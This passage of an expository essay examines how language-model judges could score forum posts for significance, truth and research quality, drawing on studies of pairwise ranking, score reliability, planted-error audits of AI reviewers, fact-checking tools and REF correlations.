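until they stop changing. At the solution, A's 22 wins give 22/(15/6 + 15/5) = 22/5.5 = 4, so A's strength stays where it is.

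The model can also estimate the odds for pairs that the judge never compared. If A has odds of 2 to 1 over B, and B has odds of 2 to 1 over C, then A has odds of 4 to 1 over C. This is why about ten comparisons per paper could be enough to rank 232 papers.

Huang and Zhou used Elo ratings, as used in chess, which express the same model on a logarithmic scale. With C at 0, B's rating is 120 and A's is 241. After each comparison, Elo changes the ratings by 32 points times the difference between the result and the expected result. A should beat C 80% of the time, so a win adds 6.4 points to A's rating and a loss subtracts 25.6. The final ratings therefore depend partly on the order of the comparisons. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all the results at once avoids this.

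A text that wins every comparison gets an infinite strength, just as a voter with a perfect record gets an infinite log-odds weight. Adding an imaginary tie against an average text prevents this. Circular preferences are harder to deal with. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 10 to 5, all three texts get the same strength, as they would if the judge had preferred each one equally often. Huang and Zhou cite earlier work that found such circles in judge models' preferences.

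Judge models also tend to favour a text because of its place in the prompt. Suppose coming first doubles a text's odds of winning, and text A is twice as strong as text B. A then wins 80% of the comparisons in which it comes first, which makes it look four times as strong as B, and 50% of those in which it comes second, which makes the two look equal. Using each order equally often gives A 65% of the wins, or odds of 1.86 to 1, close to the true 2 to 1. Random shuffling balances the orders only in the long run, so with few comparisons it is safer to run every pair in both orders.

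When a model scores a batch of texts in one prompt, a text's position can also affect its score. Five texts can be ordered in 120 ways, but five prompts are enough to put each text in each position once. Huang and Zhou shuffled the papers in their batches, but a paper's position still affected its score.

### Why scores crowd together

A model usually replies with its most probable score, which is the same for many texts. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of giving one post a 7 and a 45% chance of giving it an 8. For another post, it has a 95% chance of giving a 7 and a 5% chance of giving a 6. The average score would be higher for the first post, but both posts will usually get a 7. A pointwise prompt also includes no other text for comparison that might lead the model to use more of the scale.

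Describing each level in the rubric doesn't seem to prevent crowding, because Huang and Zhou's pointwise prompt described each level and the scores still crowded between 6 and 8. Some crowding may be accurate. For example, universities choose their best articles for the REF, so most of those articles should score well.

Different models' scores cluster in different parts of the scale. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 ICLR submissions from 0 to 10. Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 3.95 and rated 7% of the papers "weak accept" or higher. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each possible answer instead of writing text, averaged 8.43 and rated 99% "weak accept" or higher. A forum can therefore learn little from a score of 7 unless it knows how the same model scores other posts.

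### Two ways to get a finer score

Averaging repeated runs breaks many ties. If a model gives one article three stars in all 30 runs, and gives a second article three stars in 25 runs and four stars in five, their averages are 3.00 and 3.17. In all 16 of Thelwall and Mohammadi's tests, averages of five scores matched the reference judgement better than single scores did.

A program can get similar information from a single run. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. At the point where the score appears, those probabilities show how likely the model was to write each of the other scores instead. The expected score is

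expected score = Σ(k × p_k) / Σp_k

where k runs over the valid scores and p_k is the probability of each. In an example from Thelwall and Yang (2025), in *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT*, the model puts a probability of 0.3 on four stars, 0.1 on three and 0.1 on two. The rest goes to tokens that aren't scores. Dividing by the total of 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the expected score is 4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 3.4.

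Averaging repeated runs only approximates the expected score. If a model has an 82% chance of giving three stars and an 18% chance of giving four, the expected score is 3.18, but there is a 37% chance that five runs will all give three stars.

Thelwall and Yang tried several scoring methods on 96,800 REF articles with ChatGPT 4o-mini. Expected scores correlated best with the reference judgement in 24 of 34 fields, which contained 98% of the articles. The improvement over the usual prompt was slight, and in the arts and humanities expected scores were best in only three of ten fields.

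Thelwall and Yang also asked the model directly for the percentage chance of each score, which worked badly. In health and life sciences, more than half the replies gave chances of 10%, 20%, 40% and 30% for one to four stars. When the model scored those same articles, over 90% of its scores were three stars. It seems to have generated plausible-looking percentages that depended little on the article.

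Expected scores have practical limits. Some companies don't reveal token probabilities, and ChatGPT showed only the five most likely tokens. The probabilities also vary between runs, and one article's expected score ranged from 3.08 to 3.18 over five runs. If a model writes a long assessment first, the assessment may almost completely determine the score, so the probabilities will leave out most of the uncertainty. Thelwall and Yang avoided this by asking for the score immediately. The most likely score was then less accurate than one given after a discussion, but the expected score was more accurate than either.

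Finer scores can also make a small bias matter more. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the top 27.4% of papers, then told the AI reviewer that an AI agent had done much of the research for an accepted paper. With Jev's expected ratings, accepted papers were rejected 77 percentage points more often when reviewed again with this statement than without it. With ordinary ratings, the increase was 8 to 18 points for the reviewers that penalized the statement significantly. A small penalty often leaves a coarse rating unchanged, but it can lower a fine one enough to put the paper below many others with close scores.

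### Small models, worked examples and score anchors

A forum may not need a large model to score texts. Thelwall and Mohammadi tested models on 2,780 articles from six health and life-science fields, and models small enough to run on a forum's own hardware did about as well as ChatGPT 4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Smaller versions of Google's Gemma 3 were only slightly worse, except the one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which did much worse. Models that reason at length before answering were five to ten times slower and had no clear advantage. Thelwall and Mohammadi suggest that an abstract offers too little to reason about, so reasoning could still help with a full post whose argument needs checking.

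Thelwall and Mohammadi also tried putting four worked examples in the prompt, one article at each star level with its score. This improved the match with one reference judgement in nine of ten comparisons, but with another in only six of ten. The models may not have learned much from the examples, because their average scores didn't fall when the prompt included one-star and two-star articles. The program usually drew different examples for each run, which made the five scores vary more. They suspect that this variety made the average more informative. If so, a forum might get the same benefit by rewording its prompt between runs.

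Huang and Zhou used examples as anchors, showing the model the three most similar papers from an earlier year with their human scores. This did worse than plain pointwise scoring, with a correlation of 0.37 instead of 0.42, and 94% of the scores still fell between 6 and 8. They mainly blame their choice of anchors, because they had used only papers whose reviewers all agreed, and none of those scored above 8.

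Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, tested a different kind of anchor by giving the model a suggested score for the article it had to judge. They used 98 health articles that specialists had already rated from 1 to 4. When the suggestion was the specialists' score, exact matches with that score rose from 64% to 84% for the largest model, and from 49% to 55% in the least responsive set-up.

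When Preiss and Yang tried all four suggestions on each article, the model's final score matched the suggestion only 31.89% of the time. A model that ignored the suggestions and always gave an article the same score would match 25% of the time, so the suggestions had a modest effect. A forum wouldn't have the right score to suggest. If it suggested a post's karma instead, early votes could influence the model as they influence readers.

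### How often a model repeats its own score

In a University of Auckland study published in October 2026, Zongrui Yang's team had AI models review 200 ICLR papers ten times each under identical conditions, producing nearly 14,000 reviews. According to Voss (2026), in *56.5% Score Drift*, a news report on the study, GPT-6-Sol was the most consistent model, giving the same score all ten times for 56.5% of the papers. GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna did so for a little over 30%. Depending on the model, all ten scores were within one point of each other for 91.5% to 100% of the papers.

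Voss sees this as failure at a reviewer's most basic task. But this measure treats a paper with one stray score in ten the same as a paper with ten different scores. Suppose that each paper on which GPT-6-Sol varied got just two different scores. Two runs picked at random would then agree on 91% of all papers if the scores always split nine to one, but on only 76% if they always split five to five.

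People aren't perfectly consistent either. For *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), annotators twice divided the credit for each of 50 papers among its sections. The section given the most credit changed in about a quarter of the papers, and the annotators shifted about twice as much credit between rounds as the model did.

Exact repetition also becomes less likely as the scale gets finer. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), a GPT model scored 996 short answers three times on a scale from 0 to 4. It repeated its exact score only 36% of the time, but the average difference was 0.24 points. About 93% of the variation in scores came from differences between the answers rather than noise between runs (single-run reliability was 0.935). On a 100-point scale, *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) found a typical standard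 deviation of 0.7 points between runs, though from only ten papers.

Staying within one point is too easy a test when scores are bunched closely together. If nearly all papers score between 6 and 8, one point is half the range in use. Huang and Zhou's pointwise scores had a single-run reliability of only 0.417.

Grades that depend on many separate judgements can be unstable too. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on open research problems, passes a submission only if it meets every relevant rubric item, so one changed rating can reverse the result.

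### What averaging can and can't fix

If one run has reliability r and the noise is independent between runs, the average of k runs has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By the same formula, Huang and Zhou's 0.417 would rise to 0.78 with five runs and 0.88 with ten. Extra runs add little when a model's scores are already consistent. For the short-answer scores, the formula predicts a rise from 0.935 to 0.977 with three runs, which is what the study measured.

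Averaging can't remove an error that recurs in every run. In *Comparative Validation of GPT-4o-mini and Teacher Mean Scores for Automated Scoring* (2026), the model graded students' analyses of music. It was consistently too severe when the prompt contained worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and too lenient when the prompt included retrieved reference material. Combining repeated runs corrected neither problem. In general,

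average squared error = bias² + noise² / k

With a bias of 1.5 points and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the typical error of an average over n runs is √(1.5² + 1²/n). That is 1.80 points for one run and 1.53 for ten, and it never falls below 1.5. The ranking stays the same if the model adds the same 1.5 points to every post, but if it adds them only to long posts, more runs won't correct the ranking. Averaging across different models can help, but only with biases they don't share.

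Scores can also change when a company updates its model. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) found that verdicts on the same papers shifted between versions, and recommends tracking the version and checking any cutoff before using it. A forum that changed models halfway through the year would need to rescore its older posts before ranking them against new ones.

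## Scoring truth

A judge model can score a post's truth in a single reply, as it did for significance. But a score of 6 out of 10 gives the author nothing specific to dispute. Automated fact-checkers usually give each claim its own verdict instead.

### Checking a post claim by claim

A program splits the post into claims, picks out those that evidence could settle, searches for the evidence, gives each claim a verdict, and combines the verdicts into a score. Suppose the post about the school-meals trial says: "The trial covered 40 schools but analysed the pupils as if they were unrelated, and the benefit disappears once you correct for that." This sentence makes three claims. A model can check the number of schools in the trial report. To check the method, it has to find and understand the statistics section. To check whether the benefit disappears, it has to get the data and redo the calculation.

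Splitting can separate a claim from its context. Nobody could check the third claim alone, because "that" refers to something in the second. The program has to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own.

Fact-checking needs a third verdict besides true and false, because searches often find no evidence either way. *LLMpedia* (2026), a project that has a language model write an encyclopedia and then checks the result, uses "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". If the checking model marks a claim as refuted but explains that the source "does not mention" it, the program changes the verdict to insufficient, because a source that never mentions a claim hasn't refuted it. This changed 2.3% of the initial refutations. Human experts agreed with the model on about 88% to 94% of the supported and insufficient verdicts, and less often on refutations.

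The final score depends heavily on how the program counts "insufficient" verdicts. In *LLMpedia*, 68.4% of claims were supported and 30.5% were insufficient. The encyclopedia is 68% accurate if unverifiable claims count against it and 98% accurate if they are left out (68.4/69.5). A forum that counted them as errors would penalize original research, since nobody else has written about a new finding yet.

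### Nine right claims and one wrong one

Suppose the school-meals post makes ten claims. Nine are correct details, such as the year of the trial and the journal that published it. The tenth, that the trial contains a statistical error, is false. The share of correct claims is 90%, but anyone who believed the post would be wrong about the only claim that mattered.

The obvious repair is to weight claims by importance:

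score = Σ(importance × verdict) / Σ(importance)

where the verdict is 1 for a right claim and 0 for a wrong one. If the central claim counts nine times as much as a detail, the score falls to 9/18, or 50%. But the author could add nine more correct details and raise it to 18/27, or 67%. A cap is safer. If the post can't score higher than its central claim, and the checker gives that claim a 20% chance of being right, the post gets at most 20% however many details surround it.

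To use weights or a cap, the program must first identify the central claim. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) did this for 257 AI conference papers by having a model draw a graph of each paper that linked its main claims to the evidence, methods and details behind them. They treated a statement as less important the more links separated it from the nearest main claim. They had first tried picking sentences at random, which treated a claim in the abstract the same as a minor implementation detail.

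Averaging also overrates a conclusion that depends on several premises all being true. If it rests on five independent premises and each is 90% likely to be true, the average is 90%, but the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

### Facts, forecasts, arguments and values

A post usually mixes claims that need different treatment.

| Kind of claim | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
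| Settled fact | The trial covered 40 schools | The trial report |
| Contested finding | Free school meals raise test scores | A careful weighing of studies that disagree |
| Forecast | The government will extend the programme by 2028 | The outcome, in 2028 |
| Argument | This trial's result fails, so free meals don't work | Whether the conclusion follows (here it doesn't) |
| Value judgement | Feeding children matters more than their test scores | No evidence could settle it alone |

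Contested findings are hard for both people and models to judge. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (2026), two biotechnology students and two judge models used the same rubric to assess 100 outputs from systems that check biomedical claims. Agreement among the four was low on every part of the rubric, and one of the models hardly agreed with either student on the verdicts. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary ones should be higher. For contested claims, a "disputed" label would be more honest than a forced choice between true and false.

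A forecast has no truth value until the outcome is known. The usual measure is then the Brier score, (p − outcome)², where p is the forecast probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so an 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. One result is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's 80% forecasts fail one time in five. Before 2028, a forum could only compare the author's forecast with a model's, and a gap between them wouldn't show which is wrong.

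A bad argument can pass a claim-by-claim check, because every premise may be true while the conclusion doesn't follow. Models don't reliably notice this even when they read the whole text. Dycke and Gurevych (2026) tested systems that write peer reviews without human help, and their title states the result: *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*.

Value judgements should stay out of the score altogether, although many of them contain factual assumptions that a model can check separately.

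### When a truth score measures agreement

A checker that only compares a claim with what other people have written measures agreement with those people. This is nearly the same as measuring truth when the facts are settled, but it can give a low score to a post that correctly points out an error everyone else has missed. A web search for the school-meals trial will find the trial itself, news stories about it and reviews that cite it, all of which contradict the post. The more often people have repeated the error, the stronger the evidence against the post will seem.

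An ordinary accuracy test would hardly reveal the problem. If 95 of every 100 posts that contradict the consensus are wrong, a checker that rejects all 100 is 95% accurate, even though it rejects the five that are correct.

*AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models how this could affect a whole field. In the model, an AI referee accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer and a fraction r of those that disagree, whether or not they are right. Suppose the AI is wrong about a question, and 100 careful researchers, each right 80% of the time, write papers on it. About 80 papers give the right answer and 20 share the AI's mistake. If r is 0.2, the referee accepts 16 of the 80 and all of the 20, so most of the published papers are wrong.

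Papers that simply adopt the AI's answer make this worse. If q is a careful researcher's chance of being right, the correct answer keeps its majority only while the share of such papers is below

1 − 1/(q(1 + r))

With q = 0.8, the limit is 37.5% if the referee accepts all dissent and about 17% if it accepts half. If it accepts less than a quarter, the wrong answer wins even when nobody copies the AI.

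Kuhle's conclusion depends on r being the same for correct and mistaken dissent. A checker that examines the evidence in the post should accept correct dissent more often than mistaken dissent, which would weaken the conclusion. For the school-meals post, such a checker would rerun the trial's analysis instead of counting the sources that cite it.

Models can already do something similar in mathematics. Tim Gehrunger's *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes a study in which GPT-6.1 Sol searched for counterexamples to the main theorems of recent preprints. A valid counterexample refutes a theorem no matter how many people believe it. The model reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5% of 137 papers from the following two months. Gehrunger thinks the most likely explanation is that some authors had already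 checked their papers with AI and fixed the errors it found. He adds that errors may also be harder for models to detect in arguments that AI helped to write.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can test a checker without relying on anyone's opinion of a text by planting an error in the text and seeing whether the checker finds it. Results range from very poor to fairly good, depending mostly on the model.

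Alharbi's August 2026 audit, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found detection rates at the low end. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers and had two older open-weight models (models that anyone can download) review them. The models found 12.1% of the errors, and 22.2% when a sentence in the prompt told them to cross-check the paper's numbers, figures and references. Under the ordinary prompt, neither model detected reversals in the direction of an effect, such as a claim that accuracy fell with depth when the tables showed it rising. Supplying the figures lowered detection but raised the review scores. When Alharbi withheld the figures, half of the reviews described them anyway.

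Models find more errors when told to look for them, a result *FLAWS* (2025) credits to Liu and Shah (2023). But the benefit seems to shrink as models improve. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with 978 lines of detailed instructions. On astrophysics papers, the long prompt raised detection from 12% to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 37% to 53% for Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 60.5% to 61.3% for GPT-5.5.

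Zubeldia and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 preprints and tested twelve reviewing systems. The best system in astrophysics found 70.6% of the errors, and the best in machine learning found 81.1%. Two existing small models trained on past reviews found under 3%, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on.

Tools helped where reading alone wasn't enough. Claude Code, a version of Claude that can write and run programs, found 91% of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers. Misstatements of a cited paper's findings were much harder to catch. Skepthical, the one system that always retrieved and read the cited papers, caught 47% of these in astrophysics, and no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning, several systems without this step did slightly better than Skepthical, apparently because their models' training had already covered the literature. A forum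 post about an obscure subject is more like the astrophysics case.

Results from leading journals were more mixed. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tested four models on 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Hamroun planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The worst model detected 17.0% of the flaws and the best detected 60.5%. On the original articles, the models recommended major revision or rejection in 17.5% to 100% of their reviews. The model at 100% gave every article the same severe verdict, so its verdicts couldn't help anyone tell good articles from bad ones.

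Models seem better at finding errors that matter more. Teo and colleagues inserted 1,164 contradictions at different distances from the papers' main claims, and reviewing systems detected fewer of them as the distance grew. This makes the nine-to-one problem a little less worrying, because a checker is most likely to notice a contradiction in the central claim. But human raters found that 34% of a sample of the contradictions didn't fit smoothly with the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to spot than real errors.

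Checking a post claim by claim can miss omissions, because a missing statement can't be checked. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing text and others by deleting it. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about it, because researchers who try many measures and report only the successful ones can mistake a chance result for a discovery. To catch such omissions, a forum would need a separate checklist of what each kind of post should disclose.

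Planted errors may also differ from the ones people make. Litvak's first set was so easy that the models found nearly every error, and he made the next ones harder, so the 71 partly reflects his choice of difficulty. Planted errors also need checking. Litvak only spot-checked his, while *Tampered ML* (2026) had human reviewers first pick the sounder of two experiment designs, then look at the planted flaw and judge whether it was fair and consequential.

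There is less evidence on how well people do the same task. GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report from November 2026, describes an analysis in which GPT and Claude caught many more errors in medical studies than human scientists did. Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, accepts that AI is good at spotting errors, but argues that hunting for planted errors has little in common with ordinary review in the life sciences. That objection applies less here, because a forum's truth score is closer to error-spotting than to a full review.

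### False alarms

A model can easily achieve a high detection rate by flagging everything. Given the full text of articles from eight journals, the three models in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) flagged most of the articles as containing "clear errors", and one model flagged almost all of them. In 30 articles that the researchers checked, only two of the alleged errors looked plausible, and both were too complex to be sure about.

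False alarms matter most when errors are rare. Suppose a forum checks 200 claims, of which 10 are wrong. The checker catches 8 of the 10 but also flags 10% of the 190 correct claims, which is 19. More than two thirds of its 27 flags are then false alarms, even though it judged almost 90% of the claims correctly. With the same checker, a flawless post of ten claims would have one wrongly flagged on average and score 90%, the same score the misleading school-meals post got for its nine correct details.

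Planted-error studies often don't check whether a system's other comments are right. In Litvak's study, the best system caught 71 errors but made 512 comments, and nobody knows how many of the others were right. More successful systems generally made more comments. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their systems on unaltered papers, and most of the systems had false-positive rates below 10%. Complaints about mathematics were the main source of false positives.

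### How often models guess

A checker that finds no evidence should return "insufficient", but models often answer anyway. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with factual questions. Its rate is

wrong answers / (wrong answers + refusals to answer)

so it covers only the questions that a model didn't get right. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, from November 2026, the firm put the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, from late October, gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. If two models each fail to answer 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means 59 wrong answers and 41 admissions of ignorance, while a rate of 4% means 4 and 96.

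For truth scores, the second model would be much safer, other things being equal, because a wrong verdict does more harm than a missing one. But a model that rarely guesses from memory can still misreport the evidence that a search finds. *GauntletScore* (2026) cites a leaderboard from the company Vectara that measures how often models add unsupported claims when they summarize a given document. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, about twice that of GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. The newest models from four leading companies ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. A forum should therefore store the quoted passage beside each verdict so that readers can compare the two.

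### Models and professional fact-checkers

*Fact-check?* (2026) shows that comparing an AI chatbot's ratings with those of professional fact-checkers can mislead. Grok, the chatbot that users of the social network X can ask about a post, rated 51.4% of the posts it checked as true. Professional fact-checkers rated only 8.0% of their claims true, in a collection of about 118,000 claims from 39 organizations. The gap doesn't necessarily mean that Grok is too generous, because professionals choose what to check and tend to pick widely shared claims that seem doubtful. Wisconsin Watch, an outlet that instead answers questions from its readers, rated 73.7% of its claims true.

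A fair test would give the same claims to both, but searches found no 2026 study that did this with web-searching models. The closest evidence is 2025 work by DeVerna and colleagues, cited in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026). They found that models with web search and step-by-step reasoning still struggled to verify political claims unless someone supplied curated background. Models have improved a lot since then, so this is weak evidence about current ones. Their speed is a clearer advantage. According to *CoVer* (2026), models can check a claim as soon as someone posts it, whereas crowd-sourced corrections such as X's Community Notes can be as accurate as experts but come too late to stop the early spread of false claims.

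### RoastMyPost

*Announcing RoastMyPost* (Gooen, 2025) introduced a free tool that lets people run such checks on posts from LessWrong or the EA Forum. It imports a post, splits it into chunks, runs several checkers on them and adds comments in the margin. The fact checker looks up claims with Perplexity, an AI search service, before judging them, but it checks only a limited number per post because searches cost money. The forecast checker turns an author's prediction into a question for a forecasting tool and flags large differences between the two answers. The fallacy checker looks for bad reasoning without searching the web. Others check arithmetic, spelling and whether links work. An "epistemic auditor" scores the whole post, using a simple prompt and no web search.

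*Announcing RoastMyPost* calls the tool's rate of false positives "significant" and its fallacy checker "overly critical". Users who tried the tool agreed. One said it had marked a post's main thesis as false and cited as proof most of the arguments the post set out to rebut. Kuhle's model assumes that dissent is treated this way. Another user clicked through many flags and found almost none that called for an edit. He or she added that confirming true facts is of little help if the tool also marks some true facts as false and misses the real mistakes.

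Gooen looked into that user's complaints and found several causes. The fact checker seemed to have confused the number of animals killed with the number alive at any one time. In another case, a short search had turned up only official denials. Gooen thought a smarter agent would have kept searching, at a higher cost.

Some of the errors came from splitting the post. The tool found two real problems for a LessWrong user who commented on *Announcing RoastMyPost*, but it also repeatedly flagged the introduction for wild leaps of logic. The justifications were in the second half of the post, which the fallacy checker had presumably not been given. Giving the model the whole post along with each claim should prevent this, but would make every check more expensive.

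The tool ran almost entirely on Claude Sonnet 4.5 at launch, and newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Gooen recommended using it to flag possible problems for a person to check, and said it wasn't reliable enough to decide what gets published.

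## Scoring significance and the overall quality of research

A significance score estimates how much a post's claims would matter if they were true. Even a completely accurate post can be insignificant. A forum can't check significance against a source such as a trial report, but it can test the scores by comparing them with experts' current opinions of the post or with what happens to the post later.

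### What experts think now and what happens later

Experts might give the school-meals post 4 out of 10 for significance because it corrects one trial among many. If a ministry then cancels a programme that relied on that trial, the post will have mattered far more than they expected.

Citations are the usual measure of a paper's later significance because they are easy to count. Practical use and replication (other researchers repeating the work and getting the same result) are harder to track, and these measures can give different results. For example, a flawed paper may get hundreds of citations from people refuting it, and a correction may change a policy without anyone citing it.

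A model can match the experts and still miss what happens later. Suppose its scores correlate with the experts' at a, and the experts' scores correlate with later outcomes at b. The model's correlation with outcomes must then lie within

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

With a = 0.6 and b = 0.3, that is from −0.58 to 0.94. Good agreement with experts is therefore almost no evidence that a model can pick out posts that will matter later.

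Language models can probably predict experts' judgments of a paper better than its citations. Experts in a field share views about which topics and methods are worthwhile, and a model can learn those views from what they write. Citations also depend on how many people work on a subject, who publishes first and what happens in the world afterwards, and little of that is in the paper's text. But a model can learn which subjects attract citations, and so predict them without judging a paper's merit.

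Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation*, compared models with experts and citations. They used H1 Connect, a service where biomedical researchers recommend published articles. In one task, models were given titles and abstracts and asked to separate articles recommended by at least three experts from articles in the same journal issues that no expert had recommended. In another, models were asked whether an expert had rated a recommended article good, very good or exceptional.

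| Method | Correct on recommended or not | Correct on the three-level rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 53% | 35% |
| GPT-5 without examples | 69% | 39% |
| GPT-5 with six examples (best result) | 72% | 41% |
| GPT-4o-mini after further training on expert verdicts | 84% | 46% |

The models were useful for the coarse task but not much better than guessing at the fine one. The coarse task was also easier than picking out good posts on a forum, because it left out articles with one or two recommendations and had about as many good articles as bad. If only 50 of 1,000 posts deserved a recommendation, a model that judged 84% of both groups correctly would pick 42 of them, along with 152 of the others. Some articles without recommendations may also be good articles that no H1 Connect expert read.

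In the coarse task, experts' recommendations tracked citations better than the models' verdicts did. In the fine task, GPT-5's ratings tracked citations better than the experts' ratings did, even though GPT-5 agreed with the experts only about 40% of the time. When experts grade good articles finely, they seem to respond to something other than what later brings citations, and these data can't show whether the experts' ratings or citations are closer to real importance. GPT-5's training data may also include later discussion of the articles, whereas new posts on a forum won't have been discussed yet.

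Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025) mention a similar result for AI conference papers in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*. Models that compared papers in pairs identified highly cited ones better than rating-based methods did, but showed some signs of favouring established institutions.

### Tests on the Research Excellence Framework

The largest tests of models as judges of research use the REF, the UK assessment whose rubric came up earlier. In 2021 it covered 185,594 outputs, most of them journal articles. At least two experts in the field scored each one, according to *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026). They used this scale:

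| Stars | Quality in terms of originality, significance and rigour |
|---|---|
| 4 | World-leading |
| 3 | Internationally excellent, but short of the highest standards |
| 2 | Recognized internationally |
| 1 | Recognized nationally |

The scale combines three qualities into one number. A careful study of a trivial question and a rough study of an important one could both get two stars, so success on this scale doesn't show that a model can score significance separately.

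The REF destroyed the scores of individual articles and published only how many of each department's outputs got each star rating. Researchers therefore usually compare a model's score for an article with the average score of the department that submitted it. Suppose one department's articles are half four-star and half three-star, and another's, equal in number, are half three-star and half two-star. Even a judge that scored every article correctly would have a rank correlation of only 0.71 with the departmental averages, because articles of different quality share the same average. Thelwall and Mohammadi point out that this method tends to understate how well a model agrees with the experts.

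Thelwall and Yaghi (2024), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, used up to 200 articles from each of the REF's 34 fields, half from the highest-scoring departments and half from the lowest. ChatGPT 4o-mini scored each title and abstract 30 times. Its average scores had a rank correlation of 0.78 with the departmental averages in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, but only 0.08 in philosophy and −0.12 in clinical medicine, the only negative correlation. Repeating the clinical medicine test with a partly different set of articles gave almost the same figure. Correlations were generally weaker in the physical sciences than in the health and life sciences, and weakest in the arts and humanities.

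Several of these correlations were close to the highest that a perfect judge could achieve with this method, which Thelwall and Yaghi find implausible. They suggest that strong departments may be better at making the case for their work in abstracts. Comparing only the top and bottom departments should also be easier than ranking ordinary articles. *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (Thelwall, 2025) tested Gemma and found correlations that were positive in nearly every field but below 0.3 in most.

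ChatGPT gave higher scores than the experts to the health and natural sciences, and lower scores mainly to architecture and sport. Thelwall and Yaghi think it may give higher scores to the definite results of quantitative research. A forum that lists posts on all subjects together could reduce this problem by first ranking each post against others on the same subject.

### Why models miss limited significance

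*Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, January 2026) avoided the problem of the missing scores by using the private ratings that the University of Sheffield's Information School had given 58 of its journal articles. Two colleagues had reviewed each article, and a senior team had agreed a rating, which the study converted to a scale from one to four stars. ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored each article 30 times under the REF's instructions.

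The models' average scores correlated positively with the department's ratings, moderately for ChatGPT and more weakly for Gemini, which gave three stars in 95% of its replies when it had the complete PDF. The articles came from one field and their authors had chosen them as their best work, so the result may not hold for other subjects or a more mixed set of texts.

Giving the models the full text made no clear difference, as in earlier REF studies. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd, 2025) concludes from this that such scores are guesses based on patterns in the text rather than real evaluations. Guesses can still be useful for sorting, but these articles had already passed peer review. The same guesses would probably be less accurate on a forum, where anyone can post a confident summary of bad work.

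The models rarely gave low scores. When ChatGPT-4o was given the full text, its scores for the three articles that the department rated lowest averaged between 3.03 and 3.17 stars. One article with the department's top rating also averaged 3.17.

The models had particular trouble recognizing limited significance. In its review of one article, the department said that the results might be useful where the study took place but were unlikely to be noteworthy elsewhere. Gemini credited the same article with "international excellence in addressing a crucial issue". Langfeldt and colleagues suggest that the models treat every topic as important, while academics have views about which topics in their field are worth pursuing. Authors also present their work as important, so a model that relies on the text will seldom find evidence that few people need the result.

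A forum could try giving the model some of the missing context. For the school-meals post, the prompt could include how many other trials exist, whether any government relied on this one, and what people have already posted about it. The study didn't test this. Its models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer models may need less of this context.

### Agreement between people as the yardstick

A model's correlation with experts is hard to interpret without knowing how well the experts correlate with each other. If two experts' scores correlate at 0.3, a model whose scores correlate with an expert's at 0.33 ranks the texts about as well as a second expert would.

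Since noise limits even a perfect judge to √r when two reviewers correlate at r, dividing the model's correlation by √r estimates how well it matches the reviewers' shared judgement. This assumes that their errors are independent. For a model that correlates with a reviewer at 0.33:

| Correlation between two reviewers | Highest expected for any judge | Estimated match with shared judgement |
|---|---|---|
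| 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.42 |

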